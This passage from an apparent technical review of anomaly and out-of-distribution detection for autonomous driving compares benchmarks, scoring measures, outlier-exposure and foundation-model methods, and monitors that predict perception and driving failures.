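| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100 | Hidden | 96% | 14% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 327 | Hidden | 39% | 0.3% |

On Lost and Found, a detector could flag every tree and building without penalty. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) therefore evaluates its detector twice on the benchmark's images, once inside the road region and once on the full frame.

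### Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Lost and Found dates from 2016. According to Zhao and colleagues, it has 2,104 images from 13 street scenes, with 37 types of obstacle. It treats children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes includes both. A detector that correctly recognises a child as a person therefore loses points. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles, along with some labelling mistakes, which left a test set called LostAndFound-NoKnown, with 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacles.

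If a benchmark's familiar and anomalous images are both public, an entrant can train a classifier to separate those two sets, and the classifier may fail on other anomalies. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) therefore released only small validation sets and ran entrants' submitted programs on hidden images.

Fishyscapes has three parts. For Static, Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as sofas, cows and aeroplanes from Pascal VOC, a general photograph collection, into Cityscapes frames. They added synthetic fog to some of the backgrounds so that a program could not find the object by comparing the frame with the original. For Web, they pasted in objects newly collected online, and planned to replace them every three months so that each program would be tested on objects its developers had never seen. Zhao and colleagues report no update since August 2022.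 The third part uses real Lost and Found images with new labels for the whole scene. It shows whether a detector that succeeds on pasted objects is only detecting the editing.

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. The images in its anomaly track come from the web and show 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. The anomalies cover between 0.5% and 40% of the image. The obstacle track has 388 obstacles of 31 types, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, on Swiss and German roads, some photographed at night or in snow. Entrants download the images and submit their predictions.

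### One large object and four small ones

All three benchmarks report AP and FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. Large objects weigh more in both measures because each pixel counts equally. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore adds scores for components, which are connected patches of anomalous pixels.

The scoring program first converts the detector's score map into a yes-or-no map. By default, it uses the threshold with the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, which a car on the road would not have. For each true object k, it then computes an adjusted overlap:

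sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

P is the union of all predicted patches that touch the true object k, and A is the set of pixels belonging to other true objects. Removing A means that a patch covering two neighbouring objects is not penalised for joining them. An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ. A predicted patch is a false alarm if the share of its pixels that are truly anomalous is τ or less. The program computes F1 from these counts as usual and averages it over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

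Suppose an image has one million evaluated pixels. A crate covers 40,000 of them, and four bricks cover 400 each. Detector A marks the crate exactly and misses every brick. Detector B marks all four bricks exactly but only 70% of the crate. Neither marks any road pixels, and the object pixels they miss rank randomly among the road pixels by anomaly score.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
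| Anomalous pixels found | 96% | 71% |
| AP | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| FPR95 | 0% | 83% |
| Objects found at τ = 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mean component F1 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Detector A has an almost perfect pixel-level score, but a car using it would drive into the bricks. Detector B has the better component score because a partly marked crate still counts as found at most values of τ.

The default procedure for the component scores deletes predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, object that this can remove correct detections of small debris and also hides small, scattered false alarms.

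### Training with pasted outliers

Most of the leading methods use outlier exposure. Developers typically cut objects out of COCO or ADE20K, another collection of labelled photographs, paste them into Cityscapes frames and fine-tune the network on the edited images. The methods differ in what the network learns to output for the pasted pixels. Maximized Entropy makes the 19 class probabilities more equal. PEBAL and RbA lower the logits instead, and other methods add a separate class for unknown objects.

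Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of training with COCO outliers on a single network, with a DINOv2 encoder and a simple decoder. On LostAndFound-NoKnown, the AP of the softmax entropy rose from 37% to 85%, and its mean component F1 rose from 30% to 59%. On the obstacle track, its AP rose from 43% to 82%. The 43% may be a copying error, because the paper lists the same value, 42.73%, for the maximum logit. Even if it is, the LostAndFound-NoKnown result is strong evidence, because the network is the same before and after.

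The training lowered the network's segmentation overlap on Cityscapes by about 2 percentage points. In other experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, the overlap fell by 1.6 points with Maximized Entropy and 2.5 with RbA. Unknown objects are rare, so a developer may not want to accept worse recognition of cars and pedestrians to detect them better.

This training may also make the test objects less unknown to the model. COCO contains labelled animals and teddy bears, and SegmentMeIfYouCan's test images contain animals and stuffed toys. Blum and colleagues avoided this problem in their baselines by using void regions of Cityscapes as outliers instead of objects from Pascal VOC, the source of their test objects. Shoeb and colleagues note that there is little research on how the choice of outliers affects the results.

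### Pixels that no mask claims

Four of the six methods with the highest AP on the obstacle track build on Mask2Former, the mask-predicting network that Song and Lee also use. Each of its N masks has its own class probabilities, and one of the possible classes is void. The score of class k at a pixel is

q(k) = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

where mᵢ is the strength of mask i at that pixel, between 0 and 1, and pᵢ(k) is the probability that the mask shows class k. These scores do not have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once.

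RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this property. Its score is

s = −Σₖ tanh(q(k))

Suppose there are only two classes, road and car. A road pixel with class scores of 0.95 for road and 0.02 for car gets an unfamiliarity score of −0.76. A pixel on a tyre, with class scores of 0.10 and 0.05, gets −0.15, and the higher score marks it as more unfamiliar. Rescaling the tyre pixel's class scores to add up to 1 would give it a 0.67 probability of being road, which hides that neither class fits.

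Mask2Anomaly, EAM and UNO combine the same architecture with outlier exposure. EAM trains its masks to exclude the pasted objects, and UNO adds a mask query trained to detect them. These methods do not transfer easily to other kinds of network. RbA, EAM and UNO use an image encoder with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

### Foundation models as the source of features

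A third group of methods takes its features from a vision foundation model. PixOOD uses no outlier data. It models how DINOv2's patch features vary within each known class and flags patches that fit no known class. UEM places a separate module beside the segmentation network, so the network's accuracy does not change. Its score is a likelihood ratio between a model of the pasted outliers and a model of the known classes.

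LR applies the same idea to features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the object indicated by a prompt such as a point or a box. Segmenting whole objects gives cleaner outlines than scoring pixels one at a time, but an object without a prompt gets no outline. *Segment Every Out of Distribution Object* (2024) introduces S2M, which generates the prompts from an existing anomaly score. This removes the need to choose a threshold for the final mask, but S2M still misses any object that the anomaly score misses.

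The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of model. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) prompts SAM 2, the successor to SAM, to segment the road and derives anomaly scores from the result. AP on Lost and Found was 4% with a single point as the prompt, 24% with three positive and two negative points, and 71% with a bounding box added to those five points. On SOS, another set of road obstacles, the same changes raised AP from 7% to 93%. The method needs no training, but it depends on prompts that suit the camera's view of the road.

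Methods that need no training vary widely in average precision (AP). *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares results on RoadAnomaly, the 60-image predecessor of SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track. Among the training-free methods, cDNP, a nearest-neighbour score, reaches 86%, while the paper's own method, based on the network InternImage, reaches 50%. OodDINO, which requires training, has the highest AP in the comparison, at 95%.

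### Who leads, and with what data

The next table gives results from Shoeb and colleagues for SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown. F1 is the mean component F1, and all results are percentages. A dash means they list no result.

| Method | Outliers or foundation model | Obstacles: AP | FPR95 | F1 | Lost and Found: AP | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Outliers | 95.1 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 79.3 | 22.6 | 59.3 |
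| UEM | Outliers, DINOv2 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 43.3 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Outliers | 93.2 | 0.2 | 68.2 | – | – | – |
| UNO | Outliers | 93.2 | 0.2 | 77.7 | – | – | – |
| EAM | Outliers | 92.9 | 0.5 | 75.6 | – | – | – |
| LR | Outliers, SAM | 92.0 | 0.2 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 100 | 72.6 |
| PixOOD | DINOv2 | 88.9 | 0.3 | 50.8 | 85.1 | 4.5 | 44.4 |
| RbA without outliers | Neither | 87.9 | 3.3 | 50.4 | – | – | – |
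| DaCUP | Neither | 81.5 | 1.1 | 46.0 | 81.4 | 7.4 | 51.1 |
| Maximum softmax | Neither | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.3 | 30.1 | 33.2 | 10.3 |
| Embedding density | Neither | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.3 | 61.7 | 10.4 | 27.6 |

The top six methods on the obstacle track all trained with outlier data. A comparison of the two RbA rows suggests how much this helps, since AP rises by 7 points and FPR95 falls from 3.3% to 0.1%. On Lost and Found, however, PixOOD has the highest AP and DaCUP the third highest, and neither uses outlier data. Lost and Found was recorded in the same country and with the same camera settings as Cityscapes, so outlier data may matter less when the test streets resemble the training streets.

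Embedding density fits a normalizing flow to the features of a segmentation network. Its average precision is 62% on Lost and Found but less than 1% on the obstacle track, where random guessing would score 0.3%. Chan and colleagues attribute the weak result to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes.

The ranking of methods also depends on whether the benchmark counts pixels or objects. On the obstacle track, UEM is second by AP but thirteenth by component F1, while LR is sixth by AP and first by F1. On Lost and Found, LR has the best F1 but an FPR95 of 100%, the worst possible value. This is probably because objects without a SAM prompt receive the lowest score, so catching 95% of the obstacle pixels requires a threshold low enough to flag the whole road.

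The second column of the table understates the differences in training data. PixOOD needs no outliers, but it builds on DINOv2, which learned from a huge and varied image collection. Other entrants add familiar images. Papers With Code 2's *Anomaly Detection on Fishyscapes L&F*, an archive of older results, lists an AP of 69.4% for a method trained with extra street scenes from Vistas and WildDash 2. In the same list, outlier exposure raises cDNP's AP from 62.2% to 69.8%. SegmentMeIfYouCan allows all of these approaches because Chan and colleagues let entrants choose their network and training data.

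Papers differ on which methods they count as trained with outliers. Shoeb and colleagues list SynBoost, the resynthesis method, as trained without them, while Chan and colleagues mark it as needing OOD data because it learns from the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) also counts SynBoost, PEBAL, RPL+CoroCL and S2M among the methods that rely on COCO-Stuff labels or anomaly masks. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* has a more useful format, with separate columns showing whether a method retrains the segmentation network, uses outlier exposure or trains an extra network. However, its own results come from SegmentMeIfYouCan's validation images, and *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) notes that the anomaly track has only 10 of these.

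The leaders of the obstacle track have an FPR95 of 0.1%, which leaves little room to distinguish them, and Shoeb and colleagues call the current datasets saturated. *ClimaOoD* (2025) says they are too small or too limited in scenes and weather. *SAFe* (2026) also uses two newer benchmarks, OoDIS and ISSU. OoDIS adds labels for individual objects to existing images, and ISSU is a larger set that labels both known classes and anomalies. On ISSU's road obstacles, with networks trained on other data, PixOOD has an AP of 92%, compared with 76% for RbA with outliers and 66% for UNO. The methods that lead the obstacle track evidently do not lead on every new dataset.

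### Test sets for bounding boxes

An object-level monitor scores only the boxes that remain after the object detector discards those with low confidence. The usual test comes from the 2022 paper on VOS, a method that trains a detector with artificial outlier features. The in-distribution images come from BDD100K, a set of American driving images, or from Pascal VOC. The OOD images are ordinary photographs from COCO and OpenImages, chosen to contain none of the detector's classes.

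If that selection is correct, every box on an OOD photograph must be wrong, so nobody has to check the boxes one by one. The test counts all boxes on the familiar images as ID and all boxes on the other photographs as OOD. Unlike the pixel benchmarks, this test treats ID as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of OOD boxes that the monitor accepts.

The selection missed some ID objects. Wu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, searched the OpenImages part with a detector that recognises more than 500 categories. They found ID objects, such as cars, in 104 of the 1,852 images. These 220 objects accounted for 13.8% of the boxes drawn by detectors trained on BDD100K and 12.8% of those drawn by detectors trained on Pascal VOC. The counts are estimates, since the searching detector makes mistakes. But Montoya, Gomez-Villa and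 colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, inspected the images by hand and also found people, parts of people and dining tables that should have been excluded. *In or Out?* reports the same problem in image classification, where ID objects appear in more than half of some OOD test sets.

### How mislabelled boxes lower a good score

Suppose a test has 1,000 boxes in supposedly OOD photographs, but 138 of the boxes actually show cars or pedestrians. A good monitor wrongly accepts 10% of the 862 genuine OOD boxes, or 86, and correctly accepts about 95% of the 138 familiar ones, or 131. The test counts all 217 as errors, so the measured FPR95 is 21.7% instead of 10%.

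The table shows the same calculation for two other monitors. The AUROC calculation assumes that mislabelled boxes score like other ID boxes, so a mislabelled box has a 50% chance of scoring higher than another ID box.

| Monitor | True FPR95 | Measured FPR95 | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 13.1% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Good | 10% | 21.7% | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Weak | 60% | 64.8% | 0.80 | 0.76 |

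The error in FPR95 is largest for the best monitor. Under these assumptions, the monitors keep the same order, but the differences between them shrink and none can score below 13%. Wu and colleagues measured FPR95 increases of 5.6 percentage points with BDD100K and 9.9 with Pascal VOC. In this calculation, an increase of 5.6 points corresponds to a true FPR95 of about 54%, so the mislabelled images explain only a small part of the poor results.

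The labelling errors also penalize better object detectors more. A detector that finds 90% of the 220 mislabelled objects draws about 198 correct boxes that the test counts as mistakes, while one that finds half of them draws only 110.

Wu and colleagues also estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K test images, which are meant to contain only ID objects, include at least one object from outside the detector's classes. If the detector draws a box around such an object and the monitor flags it, the test wrongly counts a false alarm. The threshold then has to be looser to accept 95% of the supposed ID boxes, which lets more OOD boxes through.

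Wu and colleagues also removed unusual but genuine in-distribution objects, such as birds with rare shapes. With Pascal VOC, this lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour score from 54% to 45%. The result is useful for diagnosis but overstates how well the monitor would perform in use, where it would also encounter unusual members of familiar classes.

### Objects that never get a box

Even with cleaned images, the test includes only objects for which the detector draws a box. Montoya and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN, a common detector, drew no box on 59% of the OpenImages photographs and 45% of the COCO photographs when trained on BDD100K. Images without a box have no effect on AUROC or FPR95.

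Suppose 100 unknown objects are in view, the detector draws boxes around 10 of them, and the monitor flags 9 of those boxes. The AUROC could be close to 1, even though the system found only 9% of the objects.

FindMeIfYouCan removes the images with ID objects and compares the detector's boxes with labelled unknown objects. It reports the share of unknown objects that the system flags as unknown and the share it mistakes for familiar classes. For detectors trained on BDD100K, scores based on the network's outputs found about 3% of the unknown objects, while scores based on features found about 9%. With Pascal VOC as the ID set and unknown objects that resembled its classes, such as foxes and zebras, the average share found was about 14%. Detectors were more likely to draw a box around these similar objects, but also more likely to mistake them for a familiar class.

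These percentages depend on the detector's confidence threshold, and a lower threshold would produce more boxes for the monitor to score. The labels are also incomplete, so a correct alarm for an unlabelled object counts as an error. Many COCO and OpenImages pictures show kitchens or wildlife instead of streets, which limits their relevance to driving. A box score can therefore reflect the change of setting, much as a frame-level monitor's score can reflect a change of dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses street scenes instead and trains with synthetic outliers.

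The measure of success also affects which remedies look good. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO, a fast detector often used in real time, to treat objects resembling its known classes as background. On their two new OOD test sets, the BDD100K model's false detections fell from 1,367 to 218, and a nearest-neighbour filter reduced them further to 127. Accuracy on familiar objects fell by only about one percentage point. However, the detector achieves this reduction by ignoring unknown objects. By this measure, a detector that draws no box around a deer on the road does better than one that labels it a pedestrian, although the pedestrian label would probably make the car brake.

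## Whether a score predicts perception and driving errors

An unfamiliar scene is dangerous mainly when it causes the driving system to make an error. A safety monitor therefore has to separate correct outputs from wrong ones, but most of the tests so far measured whether a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The table shows where the two tasks differ.

| | Correct output | Wrong output |
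|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The network segments a clear street correctly. Nobody needs an alarm, and a perfect OOD detector raises none. | The network misses a pedestrian on a clear street. The car needs an alarm, but a perfect OOD detector raises none. |
| Unfamiliar input | The network segments a snowy street correctly. A perfect OOD detector raises an alarm that nobody needs. | The network labels a sofa as road. The car needs an alarm, and a perfect OOD detector raises one. |

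An OOD detector can stand in for an error detector only if familiar inputs rarely cause errors and unfamiliar ones usually do.

### The case for detecting errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong outputs, whether or not the input is familiar. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right, D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the true answer. The monitor should flag every input outside this set. Two networks trained on the same images have different scopes, so each needs a different ideal monitor, whereas the definition of OOD depends only on the training data. Deciding which inputs count as OOD also takes judgement, while anyone with labelled images can check whether an output is wrong.

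One of their examples is a classifier that labels small photographs (CIFAR-10) with 93.7% accuracy. Brightening the photographs by a factor of 2, 3 or 4 lowers the accuracy to 80.4%, 55.2% or 37.9%. Suppose a test mixes equal numbers of original and brightened photographs, and a perfect OOD detector flags exactly the brightened ones. The table shows how well this detector would find the classifier's errors.

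| Brightness factor | Share of errors flagged | Share of alarms that point to an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 91% | 62% |

When photographs are brightened by a factor of 2, a detector with an AUROC of 1 misses a quarter of the errors, and four in five of its alarms are unnecessary. The share of errors it catches also depends on how many photographs are brightened. If only 1% were brightened, by a factor of 3, the same detector would flag 7% of all errors, because nearly all errors would occur on ordinary photographs.

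Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 tests, combining two network designs with 27 pairs of familiar and OOD image sets. When the OOD images showed new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The median was lower for changes in appearance and for adversarial attacks.

They also compared six real monitors on both tasks, and the rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which flags images whose features lie outside boxes drawn around the training features, found the largest share of errors but did not have the highest recall for OOD images. All the networks classified small photographs, so the percentages may not hold for street scenes.

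There are still good reasons to test for OOD. Guérin and colleagues concede that a network cannot be right about an object whose class it lacks, such as the sofa in the lane, so detecting a new class always means detecting an error. Tests of error detection also need labelled errors, so they can include only failures that someone has already recorded. Guérin and colleagues recommend adding OOD images to these tests, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

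An OOD alarm can also be useful when the current output is right. Developers support their safety arguments with an error rate measured on test images, which applies only to similar images. The alarm can warn that the car has left the conditions where that rate holds. This is a decent reason to slow down in unfamiliar weather, but a weak reason to reject a particular output.

### Rejecting pixels on recorded streets

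The filtering test on Indian roads discarded whole frames. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) discarded individual pixels and measured how much this reduced the remaining errors. They used PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabV3+, all segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes.

Each network outputs 19 class probabilities for every pixel. Henriksson and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the outputs for correctly labelled training pixels. A new pixel's score is the Mahalanobis distance from its output to the Gaussian of its predicted class. This is a distance score, but like a confidence score, it uses only the network's output.

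Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the monitor accepts. Risk is 1 minus the overlap between predicted and true regions, computed on the accepted pixels. The example safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table shows results for PSPNet and for DeepLabV3+ with a ResNet-101 encoder.

| Test images | PSPNet: risk before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk | DeepLabV3+: risk before rejection | AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
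|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 17.5% | 0.89 | 99.2% | 19.1% | 0.88 | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation (Karlsruhe) | 27.2% | 0.76 | 86.2% | 25.3% | 0.79 | 93.5% |
| A2D2 (south-eastern Germany) | 40.6% | 0.64 | 0.3% | 31.2% | 0.69 | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 53.1% | 0.63 | 0.1% | 42.6% | 0.73 | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 54.9% | 0.61 | 0.2% | 42.7% | 0.69 | 0.1% |

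Rejecting about 1% of the pixels is enough to meet the risk limit on Cityscapes, but on American streets the monitor would have to reject nearly all of them. Keeping half the pixels there would require a risk limit of 28.6%, even with DeepLabV3+.

The AUROC column probably explains why. It appears to measure how well the distance separates correct pixels from wrong ones, and it falls as the streets become less familiar. The score therefore gets worse at finding errors as they become more common.

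With PSPNet, stricter rejection raised the risk on several datasets because the network was more confident in some misclassified pixels than in correct ones, so the monitor discarded the correct ones first. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that rejection can drastically reduce risk even on unseen datasets. Their results support this for KITTI-360, but on BDD100K the monitor has to reject almost the entire image to achieve that reduction.

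These figures are partly optimistic, because the study varied the threshold separately for each image, between that image's lowest and highest distance, which a car could not do. Some of the "errors" may also just be differences in labelling, since A2D2 divides some classes more finely than Cityscapes does, and this may make the figures look worse than they should.

### Predicting when a simulated car leaves the road

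In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine which camera images it receives next, so a small steering error can grow into a crash. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) tested whether monitors raise an alarm in the last three seconds before a simulated car leaves the road. The car steered with DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle.

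They compared four kinds of monitor. A deep ensemble is several copies of the steering network trained from different random starting values, and its score is the variance of their steering angles. Monte Carlo dropout measures the variance over repeated passes through a single network, as in the Bayesian confidence scores. SelfOracle uses the reconstruction error of the camera image. ThirdEye derives its score from an attention map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the steering.

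The drives included 265 failures in three groups. Two groups occurred in extreme or moderate bad weather, which was absent from the sunshine-only training data. The third occurred in sunshine with a steering network whose developers had deliberately introduced faults in training, so it represents wrong output on familiar input.

The study reports F3, which is 10PR / (9P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. F3 gives much more weight to recall than F1 does. The table shows averages over warning windows of one, two and three seconds.

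| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty network in sunshine | Mean | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 | 17.7 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 | – |

SelfOracle beats the small ensemble in extreme weather but comes last when the network is faulty. We would expect this from the two-by-two table, because a sunny road is a familiar input even when the car steers badly.

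SelfOracle still detected 82% of the failures in sunny conditions one second before they happened, but only 41% three seconds before. A likely reason is that a car about to leave the road is already at an odd angle, which makes the camera image unfamiliar. By then, the car may have too little time to recover.

F3 weights recall more heavily than precision, so a detector can score well despite many false alarms. In extreme weather, ThirdEye had an F3 of 66, with a recall of 94% and a precision of 19%, so about four in five of its alarms were false. ThirdEye also took about 100 times as long per image as the ensembles.

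The ensembles did very well, but two details of the study favour them. Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and confidence levels on the same drives they used to report the results. The ensembles also appear to have scored recordings of earlier drives, and their members were newly trained networks that steered reliably. In the sunny group, they would therefore have measured how much reliable networks disagreed about the faulty car's camera images, not how uncertain the faulty network was. Such disagreement is still a useful warning, but obtaining it amounts to running a better driving system alongside the faulty one.

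### Predicting collisions in a complete driving system

In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) moved from a steering network to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. Apollo drove through two kinds of traffic scene in the CARLA simulator: highways where vehicles cut in, and intersections where no signal protected the car's right of way.

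FusionMonitor takes in the modules' outputs over the last ten frames and predicts whether a collision will occur within three seconds. It learns to do this from simulated collisions. The baselines are SelfOracle, the estimated time to collision, and RSS, a set of formulas for safe distances between vehicles. The table gives AUROC over individual frames, counting those in the last three seconds before a collision as positive.

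| Monitor | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| RSS | 0.688 | 0.668 |
| SelfOracle | 0.782 | 0.903 |
| FusionMonitor, control commands only | 0.797 | 0.932 |
| FusionMonitor, all modules | 0.872 | 0.965 |

SelfOracle did better than the distance formulas, which is surprising because the scenes differed mainly in the positions, speeds and timing of the vehicles. This may be because a vehicle close to the camera is hard to reconstruct, or because most collisions happen on the same stretch of the intersection, so any score that rises there will do well. The study does not separate these explanations. FusionMonitor also had the advantage of training on collisions.

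The version given only steering, throttle and brake commands slightly outscored SelfOracle in both scenes. How the car is driving may therefore provide as much warning as how unfamiliar the camera image looks.

On the highway, the ranking of SelfOracle and FusionMonitor depends on how many consecutive warnings count as an alarm. The table shows the share of collisions detected when the thresholds are set to give false alarms on 5% of safe frames.

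| Warnings required | SelfOracle | FusionMonitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 81.3% |
| 10 in a row | 12.0% | 34.7% |

SelfOracle's 97.3% is only slightly higher than a monitor could score by warning at random. The last three seconds before a collision contain about 59 frames. If a monitor raised random, independent warnings on 5% of frames, it would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of raising at least one in that period. Requiring ten warnings in a row removes nearly all such accidental successes but delays the alarm by half a second.

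Even the better monitor, FusionMonitor, would be hard to use on the highway. Only 2.7% of the frames there precede a collision, so its precision at the same threshold is 20%. Cheng and colleagues then searched for simulated scenes that it got wrong and retrained it on them, which raised precision to 23.5% and recall from 47% to 54%.

### Which shifts make a driving policy fail

An OOD score is more useful if the shifts it detects are the ones that cause failures. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured these failures but did not test any OOD score. They trained networks to steer and control speed from camera images, then tested them in VISTA, a simulator built from real recordings. A drive succeeded if no failure ended it within 200 steps, or nearly seven seconds.

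The experiments varied the setting, season, weather, time of day and other road users, one at a time and in combination. Moving from rural to urban roads or from day to night each lowered success by about 31% on average. Replacing cars with animals lowered it by 10%, and rain by 7%. A perfect rain detector that stopped the car whenever it rained would therefore mostly interrupt drives that would have succeeded.

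The drop was 15% from summer to spring but 85% from autumn to spring. The second figure must come from networks trained on autumn roads, so the difference may reflect the training data as much as the season.

The next table shows the success rates of the network with the highest average, which uses features from the foundation model BLIP-2. Its training data came from rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the other road users.

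| Change from the training conditions | Number of changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| Night | 1 | 92.1% |
| Urban | 1 | 60.6% |
| Urban, night | 2 | 84.8% |
| Winter, snow | 2 | 99.1% |
| Urban, rain, animals | 3 | 84.8% |
| Winter, snow, animals | 3 | 98.7% |

A score that grew with the number of changes from the training conditions would rank some drives in the wrong order. A snowy winter road with animals differs from those conditions in three ways but causes almost no failures, while a dry urban street by day differs in one way and causes failures in two drives out of five.

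The same shift also affects networks differently. After a single change, this network succeeded in 89% of drives on average, while a convolutional network trained on the same conditions and tested on the same unfamiliar scenes succeeded in 41%. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that when to raise an alarm depends on the network as well as the input. However, Mallak and Maalouf used short simulated drives, and the BLIP-2 version took more than two seconds per frame, which is far too slow for a car.

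### An audit of monitors that use internal features

Many monitors read a network's internal features, on the assumption that these contain warnings absent from the output. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this assumption on two systems, VAD and LaneSegNet. VAD converts camera images into a bird's-eye view of the surroundings and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. LaneSegNet uses seven cameras to map the nearby lanes.

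The audit compares two ways of using features, a density score and a supervised probe. The density score comes from a Gaussian mixture and measures only unfamiliarity, because it uses no information about errors. The probe is a small network that learns from labelled failures to predict new ones. The driving networks stay unchanged.

For VAD, a frame counts as a failure if the planned path is on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if the plan collides with a road user that the human avoided. Of the 5,119 validation frames, 31% are failures.

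| Information the monitor receives | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Front-camera features | Density | 0.500 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | Density | 0.526 |
| Vehicle state and driving command | Supervised | 0.753 |
| Planned path and driving command | Supervised | 0.815 |
| Planning features | Supervised | 0.844 |
| Vehicle state, command and planned path | Supervised | 0.900 |
| All of these plus planning features | Supervised | 0.890 |

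Here the density scores predict failures at close to chance level. The planning features predict them better, but not as well as a monitor that doesn't use those features. That monitor needs only the vehicle's state (such as its speed), the command (such as "turn left") and VAD's planned path.

Several things could explain why unfamiliarity predicts these failures so poorly. The validation frames come from the same dataset as the training frames, so few are likely to be unfamiliar. The density scores also use features averaged over the whole image or map, which can hide a local anomaly. Finally, many of the failures are errors in speed, which do not make the camera image unusual. After three seconds, 79% of the planned positions are more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver's, while only 32% are more than a metre to the side.

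The density scores did better on LaneSegNet, where a failure means that the predicted lane lines are on average more than half a metre from the true ones. Advani and colleagues measure this with the Chamfer distance, which averages the distances from points on each line to the nearest points on the other.

| Information the monitor receives | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image features, averaged over each camera image | Density | 0.636 |
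| Image features from the lower half, where the road is | Density | 0.679 |
| Bird's-eye-view features in four areas | Density | 0.729 |
| Image and bird's-eye-view features | Supervised | 0.780 |
| Predicted lanes | Supervised | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes plus both kinds of features | Supervised | 0.811 |

The best density score flagged 16% of the frames, which had a mean error of 0.66 metres, compared with 0.47 metres for the rest. Unfamiliarity therefore gives some warning of bad lane maps, and more when the features preserve where things are. But details of the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, curvature and width, give a better warning.

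#### Testing whether the features add anything

A probe's AUROC of 0.844 suggests that internal features are useful. The harder question in the audit is whether they improve a monitor that already has all the information available outside the network. Advani and colleagues first train a strong monitor on that outside information, then train the same kind of classifier with the features added to its inputs, and compare the two on identical frames. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeat the comparison on random resamples of the validation data, keeping related frames together.

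For LaneSegNet, adding the features changed AUROC by −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.008. Repeating the training with five random seeds gave a change of +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to 0.027. Combining the scores of two separate monitors gave +0.007, with an interval from −0.002 to 0.015. All three intervals include zero. When the monitor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest was 32.9% without the features and 32.8% with them. A small benefit is still possible, but a large one is unlikely with these methods.

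The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. VAD's planning features beat the vehicle state alone and the planned path alone but lose to the two combined, so a comparison with either one alone would have suggested that the features were necessary.

The comparison could be called circular because the planned path helps define the failure, so Advani and colleagues repeated it with other definitions of failure. The last two definitions in the table depend on the positions of road users or road edges, which the outside monitor does not receive.

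| Failure of VAD's plan | Planning features | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
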